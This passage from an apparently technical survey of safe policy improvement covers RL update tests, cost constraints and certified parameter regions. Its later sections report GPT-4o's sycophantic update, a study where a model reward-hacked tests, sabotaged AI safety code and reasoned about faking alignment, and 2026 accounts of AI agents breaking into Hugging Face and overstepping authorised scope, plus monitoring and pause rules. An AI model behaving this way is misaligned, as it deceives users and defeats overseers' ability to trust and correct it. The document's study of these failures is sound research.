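With little training data, step 2 tends to find a candidate that looks excellent but then fails the test. A second version therefore searches only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one, as in conservative policy iteration, and uses cross-validation to choose the proportions.

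In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the strict bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation. With an approximate bound based on resampling the data, as few as 50 were enough. The researchers also tested the method on an advertising task that used data from a large company. The method wrongly accepted policies less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car and never in the other tasks, against an allowed rate of 5%.

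These experiments ran the procedure repeatedly and reused earlier test data, which makes the guarantee approximate. The paper also gave $2\delta$ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one error in $k$ rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and provides no guarantee from then on.

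### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

A test of the whole policy may reject a candidate because of a few actions with too little data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that changes the old policy only where there is enough data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state and keeps the old policy's probability for any action whose count is below a threshold. It gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

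For example, suppose the old policy chooses among three actions in a state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log contains 400, 250 and 3 examples of them. With a threshold of 20 examples, the third action keeps its probability of 0.2, and the better of the first two gets the remaining 0.8. SPIBB estimates a model of the environment from the log and uses it to repeat this choice in every state until the policy stops changing.

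Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times for each setting on a five-by-five grid, where the old policy's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Ordinary learning from the log improved the average return but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with large datasets, because an action seen once or twice looked good by chance. A SPIBB variant that may lower the probability of a rare action, but never raise it, had a higher return than the old policy even when averaged over only its worst 1% of runs. This variant has no safety guarantee, but it usually did better than the version that has one.

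A neural network version of SPIBB also improved a simulated helicopter's policy from as few as 10,000 recorded steps. Ordinary deep Q-learning on the same data made the policy worse. But when the old policy was poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary learning did better.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits the loss to a statistical error term minus the improvement the estimated model predicts. For the grid, with a threshold of 20, a discount factor of 0.95 and an error rate of 5%, the error term is about 128, although the return cannot exceed 1. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each action in each state. *More for Less* (2023) also finds that leading methods need many samples for a practical guarantee, and derives bounds that need substantially fewer.

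SPIBB does not multiply probability ratios, so its error term does not grow exponentially with the horizon, as the amount of data needed for importance sampling can. But it needs a way to count similar situations, which is difficult when states are images or long texts.

### Letting the user define harm

A higher return may not be the only requirement. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed the Seldonian framework, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g$, and an error rate, $\delta$. The algorithm must then satisfy

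$$\Pr\big(g(\pi')\le0\big)\ge1-\delta$$

for the policy $\pi'$ that it returns. If $g$ is the old policy's return minus the new one's, this is the requirement that high-confidence policy improvement meets. Several constraints can apply at once, each with its own error rate.

They tested the framework on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose the insulin dose before each meal, and $g$ was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the old policy. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased dangerously low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%.

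The constraint applies only to the average amount of harm, and the framework cannot prevent harm that the user never thought to measure.

*Conformal Policy Control* caps the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the old policy's, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole candidate. Raising the cap shifts behaviour from close to the old policy to nearly that of the new one. Using only data from the old policy, the method raises the cap as long as the estimated risk plus a safety margin stays within the user's limit. In the design of biological molecules, Prinster and colleagues found that a moderate risk limit could even improve results, because fewer evaluations went to infeasible designs.

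### Testing every update during training

The same idea can protect a whole training run. Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, run a few evaluation episodes after each round of training and compare three rules:

- Lookback accepts the new parameters only if their average return is at least as high as the old ones'.
- Mix-up averages the old and new parameters, and keeps the result if it scores better than the old policy.
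- Three-Points keeps whichever of the old, new and averaged parameters scores best.

They tested these rules on eight simulated control tasks, with five random seeds, 100,000 steps per run and five evaluation episodes per policy. Three-Points raised the average return of DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, on all eight tasks, but it helped PPO and TRPO on only three each. DDPG's return rose from 576 to 931 on HalfCheetah, while TRPO's fell from 1,196 to 724 on Hopper. The evaluation episodes also served as training data, so the method needed no extra interaction with the environment, but training took about 20% longer.

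Five episodes are too few for a reliable comparison. An update that lowers the average return by half the standard deviation of single-episode returns passes a five-episode Lookback test about 21% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for a 50-episode test. In a separate test with DDPG on Hopper, 50 to 100 episodes worked best, while 200 slowed progress.

The theory allows each accepted update to lower the return by up to $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the evaluation error. For returns between 0 and 1, ten updates and an error rate of 5%, achieving $\epsilon=0.01$ takes about 30,000 episodes per policy. With five episodes per policy, the permitted loss is 1.55, which is more than the largest possible loss of 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. Small losses can also add up over successive updates because each comparison uses new estimates.

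*Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) lets training continue and returns to a saved policy only after a large fall in performance. The program alternates 30 training episodes with 20 evaluation episodes. It compares each of the 20 new scores with each of the 20 scores of every saved policy. If the current policy wins fewer than 10% of the comparisons with some saved policy, the program restores the saved policy against which the current one did worst.

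Two equally good policies would produce a result lopsided enough to meet this threshold only about one time in a million, so the threshold should not be read as a 10% error rate. If scores are normally distributed, the program would usually react only after the average fell by about 1.8 standard deviations. Small declines can still trigger a reversal once they add up, because the comparison includes much older policies.

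Ctrl-Z improved DDPG on five of six simulated robot tasks with randomly altered training settings, and it did not significantly harm the more stable TD3. It uses 40% of its episodes for evaluation, though it also trains on them. Dasagi and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation may be expensive on a real robot.

### Which test suits which setting

In a simulator, failures do no damage and the old and new policies can run under identical random conditions, so large paired trials are the natural choice. Reward Profiling and Ctrl-Z have to run a bad policy before rejecting it, so they also suit simulators, especially for unstable methods such as DDPG.

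On a physical system, each trial takes time and may cause damage. Engineers can first use old logs to rule out poor candidates, and SPIBB to confine changes to familiar situations. They can then compare the best candidate with the old policy in supervised trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides a test for robots that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without the extra errors that repeated checking normally causes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to scores that are more informative than success or failure, which can further reduce the number of trials. If the robot must also learn on the real machine, every intermediate policy has to be safe, which is the aim of Safe Policy Gradient.

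Importance sampling suits deployed services because they usually have plenty of logs and their interactions are often short. High-confidence policy improvement can screen a candidate policy before any user is exposed to it. The operator can then send a small random share of traffic to the candidate and compare the two policies directly. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian split between choosing a candidate and testing it, and its method may also return no solution. Long responses still produce extreme weights if the test relies on importance sampling.

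### When conditions change

All of these tests assume that future conditions will resemble those in the data. Suppose a candidate's return is 0.04 higher than the old policy's in good weather, which accounts for 90% of episodes, and 0.16 lower in bad weather. Its average return is 0.02 higher, and a large enough test would correctly accept it. If bad weather later accounts for 30% of episodes, its average return will be 0.02 lower than the old policy's.

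A new policy that beats the old one in testing can later do worse than it, even if neither policy changes, because conditions can shift. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because users' behaviour keeps changing. An operator can detect such a reversal by keeping the old policy running on a small share of traffic, and can report results separately for conditions that are likely to become more common.

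Testing the average return also gives little information about rare disasters. Even if none occurs in 7,490 episodes, the true rate could be as high as one in 2,500. The result applies only to the frozen policy that was tested, so further training requires another test. The test also misses any behaviour that the reward does not measure.

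## Safety when behaviour changes unexpectedly after an update

Monotonic improvement guarantees safety only if the starting policy is safe and the reward accounts for every kind of danger, such as lost money, a broken machine or an injured person. Papini and colleagues assume both. Under these assumptions, every later policy is also acceptable as long as no update lowers the return.

The argument is strongest for a robot that has to learn on its own hardware, such as a walking robot whose only serious risk is a fall. Engineers could start it with a slow, tested gait, reward it for distance, and subtract the cost of repairs after each fall. The reward would then reflect their own trade-off between speed and damage. With high probability, a method such as Safe Policy Gradient would keep each new gait at least as good as the last, as measured by that reward.

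### Three ways a higher return can be less safe

Rare outcomes can worsen while the average return rises. Suppose a robot earns up to 1 per episode for distance and loses 50 for each fall.

| Gait | Average distance reward | Falls per 10,000 episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gait | 0.50 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Faster gait | 0.90 | 50 | 0.65 |
| Worst gait the guarantee allows | 1.00 | 110 | 0.45 |

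The faster gait has a higher return but falls five times as often. The change is worthwhile if a penalty of 50 accurately reflects the harm of a fall, but not if a fall can injure a bystander and the engineers wanted to limit falls regardless of any gain in speed. Raising the penalty to 500 helps, but a gait with the same return as the starting gait could still fall twice as often. A short trial can easily miss the increase in falls, because the faster gait has a 37% chance of completing 200 episodes without one.

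An update can cause harm that the reward doesn't measure. Achiam and colleagues give the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a product and could damage the plant or hurt people working nearby. If the reward counts only finished products, an update can cause more injuries without lowering the return.

The program can exploit the reward. Suppose the walking robot measures distance with a sensor on its leg, and shaking the leg on the spot scores 1.0 while the best real gait scores 0.9. Once the robot has learned to shake its leg, a method guaranteed never to lower the return cannot go back to walking.

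### A separate limit on cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm for which Achiam and colleagues derived their return bound, keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a limit of its own. The user defines a cost, such as 1 for each step in a forbidden area. Write $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total cost, $A^C_\pi$ for the corresponding advantage and $\ell$ for the limit. Each update solves

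$$\max_{\pi'}\ L_\pi(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)A^C_\pi(s,a)\le\ell$$

and a limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence between the new and old policies. The left-hand side of the constraint is a surrogate for the new policy's cost, and it uses the old policy's visits just as the surrogate for the return does.

In practice, CPO replaces the objective and the cost by their slopes, $g$ and $b$, and the KL divergence by its quadratic approximation. The step is then

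$$\Delta=\frac1\lambda F^{-1}(g-\nu b),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The number $\nu$ acts as a price on cost, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. CPO calculates both afresh at every update. If the policy is already at its limit and the natural gradient would raise the cost, $\nu$ is just large enough to keep the predicted cost where it is. A line search then checks the constraints on the sampled data. If the policy has broken the limit so badly that no permitted step can repair it, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

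Since the constraint applies to a surrogate, the true cost can exceed the limit. The bound on the excess has the same form as the bound on a fall in the return, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages:

$$J_C(\pi')\ \le\ \ell+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\bar A^C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The front-and-back task shows where the excess comes from. Suppose action 1 in the back state costs 1, so the true cost is $p^2$, and the cost limit is 0.05. From $p=0.1$, the surrogate cost of moving to $p'$ is $0.2p'-0.01$. A step to $p'=0.3$ seems to meet the limit exactly, but its true cost is 0.09. The KL limit keeps such errors small. With $\delta=0.01$, steps near the cost limit change $p$ by less than 0.06, and the true cost exceeds 0.05 by about 0.003 at most.

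The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for long tasks, because its bound is as loose for costs as for returns. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, it guarantees an excess cost below 1 only if the largest expected cost advantage is below about 0.0007.

CPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle wider than their safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the average cost close to its limit throughout training. A method that gradually adjusts the penalty on cost usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it earlier in training, for instance when a four-legged robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty. Results with fixed penalties depended heavily on the size of the penalty. On one task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned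 to collect any reward.

Like the Seldonian framework, CPO limits only the average amount of harm, and only harm that the user has defined. Ignoring discounting, an average limit of ten forbidden steps per episode allows ten in every episode, or a hundred in one episode out of ten and none in the rest.

### A certified region of parameters

Costs and rewards can also change after training, when engineers adapt a policy to a new task. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a method for doing this without losing safe behaviour on the old task. The method looks for a region of parameters in which every policy is safe on that task, then keeps all further training inside the region.

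1. An engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
2. Around the old policy's parameters, the program finds the largest box it can certify. Each parameter has its own permitted range.
3. PPO trains the policy on the new task. After every gradient step, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end.

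Certifying a box requires checking infinitely many networks at once. The program uses interval bound propagation, which takes the range of each weight and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each neuron could produce. This gives a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions.

If three of four actions are safe and their total probability exceeds 0.75, at least one of them has a probability above 0.25. The unsafe action has a probability below 0.25, so it cannot be the most likely one. With up to $M$ safe actions in any listed state, the general threshold is $M/(M+1)$. Under the theorem, if the lower limit exceeds this threshold in every listed state, an unsafe action is never the most likely one for any policy in the box on the old task.

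Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the program has to reach a goal without falling through holes, and the new task moves the holes. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the alternatives, penalises but does not forbid changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. The table gives averages over ten seeds on a four-by-four grid.

| Method | Listed states with a safe first choice | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
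|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Ordinary PPO made unsafe choices in only 12% of the listed states, but its route on the old task nearly always passed through one of those 12%. In the second task, Poisoned Apple, both alternatives to SafeAdapt also made unsafe choices in 7% of the listed states, though no old-task episode reached any of those 7%. SafeAdapt made no unsafe choices, but its reward on the old task still fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary PPO, because the certificate covers avoiding poisoned apples but not collecting good ones.

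The certificate applies only to the old task, so it gives no protection against the new task's hazards. The box may also contain no policy that does well on the new task. The certificate assumes that the program always takes its most likely action, but PPO samples actions during training, and at a temperature of 1 a certified policy may still give an unsafe action a probability of almost a quarter. The method also needs a finite list of states and a correct safety label for every action in them. These are easy to provide on a grid but not for a language model, where every possible text is a state.

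### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates on examples of ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

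Adding a new reward signal can change a policy's behaviour unexpectedly even when the optimisation has no fault. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while an agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer receives 0.76 and the agreeable one 0.66. At 50%, the candid answer receives 0.70 and the agreeable one 0.75, so an update that moves the policy towards agreeable answers raises the return. A guarantee of monotonic improvement also cannot be used to compare the versions before and after such a change, because their returns add up different rewards.

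Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. User ratings were one of the measures in the user trials and also part of the new reward. To the extent that the trials relied on these ratings, they repeated the training signal and could not reveal what was wrong with it.

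By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

Both accounts point to the reward. No public evidence ties the change to long steps, noisy gradients or any other instability in the updates.

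### Behaviour learned from exploitable rewards

Several things changed at once in the GPT-4o case, which was not an experiment. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of exploitable rewards more directly. The researchers gave a pretrained language model texts about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. One way to cheat was to end the test program early with a code that signals success.

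At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests of behaviour that the training tasks had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it produced reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its responses. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts then improved its behaviour in chats, but the problems persisted in tasks where it acted on its own.

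In a comparison run, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The side effects of training on the same exploitable tasks can therefore vary greatly with how the prompt presents the exploit. The researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that allowed them, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary training. The experiments do show that updates can raise the reward on one kind of task and do serious harm elsewhere.

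### Training pauses and safety cases in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them itself and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it studied smaller ones.

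Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework. Under the new rules, classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation for the activity it covers.

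In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because new capabilities keep making models harder to predict.

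Under the reward guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks and should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The automated graders that set the reward should not see the model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its actions, and monitors would lose a source of evidence.

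*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, a second team member writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by removing or resampling parts of the training, and OpenAI should publish the findings.

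OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access.

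No public evidence ties the Hugging Face attack or the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra to unstable updates. The attack exposed weak containment, and a stable training run can still produce a model that oversteps its authority if the reward or the training environment reinforces this. Most published remedies would help whatever the cause, because they limit what a model can access and how long it can misbehave unnoticed.

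### Do small steps make harmful change easier to catch?

Small, monitored steps have a firm mathematical justification. The total variation distance between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses limits how much the frequency of any behaviour can change, just as it limits the change in the success rate. At a distance of 0.01, no type of response to a prompt can become more than one percentage point more common. This limit applies even to behaviour that nobody thought to measure, whereas no guarantee about the return can provide such a limit.

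By the same calculation, fifty such updates can make a harmful type of response 50 percentage points more common, and each update may raise the return if the reward favours such responses. Suppose these responses start at 5% of the total and rise by one percentage point per update, and testers check 1,000 responses from each version. The first increase is about the size of the sampling error, so a comparison with the previous version would usually miss it. After ten updates, the difference from the original policy is more than seven times the sampling error. Testers who compare each version with the original policy would see the change, provided that they test for this behaviour.

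Practical experience gives both views some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on a task for a long time. This use revealed failures that the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

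The GPT-4o update is evidence of harmful interactions between changes more than of slow drift. It is often used as an example of drift because each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI combined the changes in one release, and the problem was obvious within days. In the reward-hacking experiment, the wider misbehaviour also appeared fairly suddenly. Slow build-up through many harmless-looking updates is clearly possible, but these cases do not show how common it is.

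A fixed reference also matters during training. TRPO centres its trust region on the newest policy, so the region moves with every update and does not limit the total change. SafeAdapt's box stays around the original parameters, and CPO compares the cost with the same limit at each update, so neither lets small permitted changes accumulate indefinitely. A KL penalty towards the initial language model has a similar but weaker effect, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. However, any fixed reference can also rule out large changes that would have been improvements.
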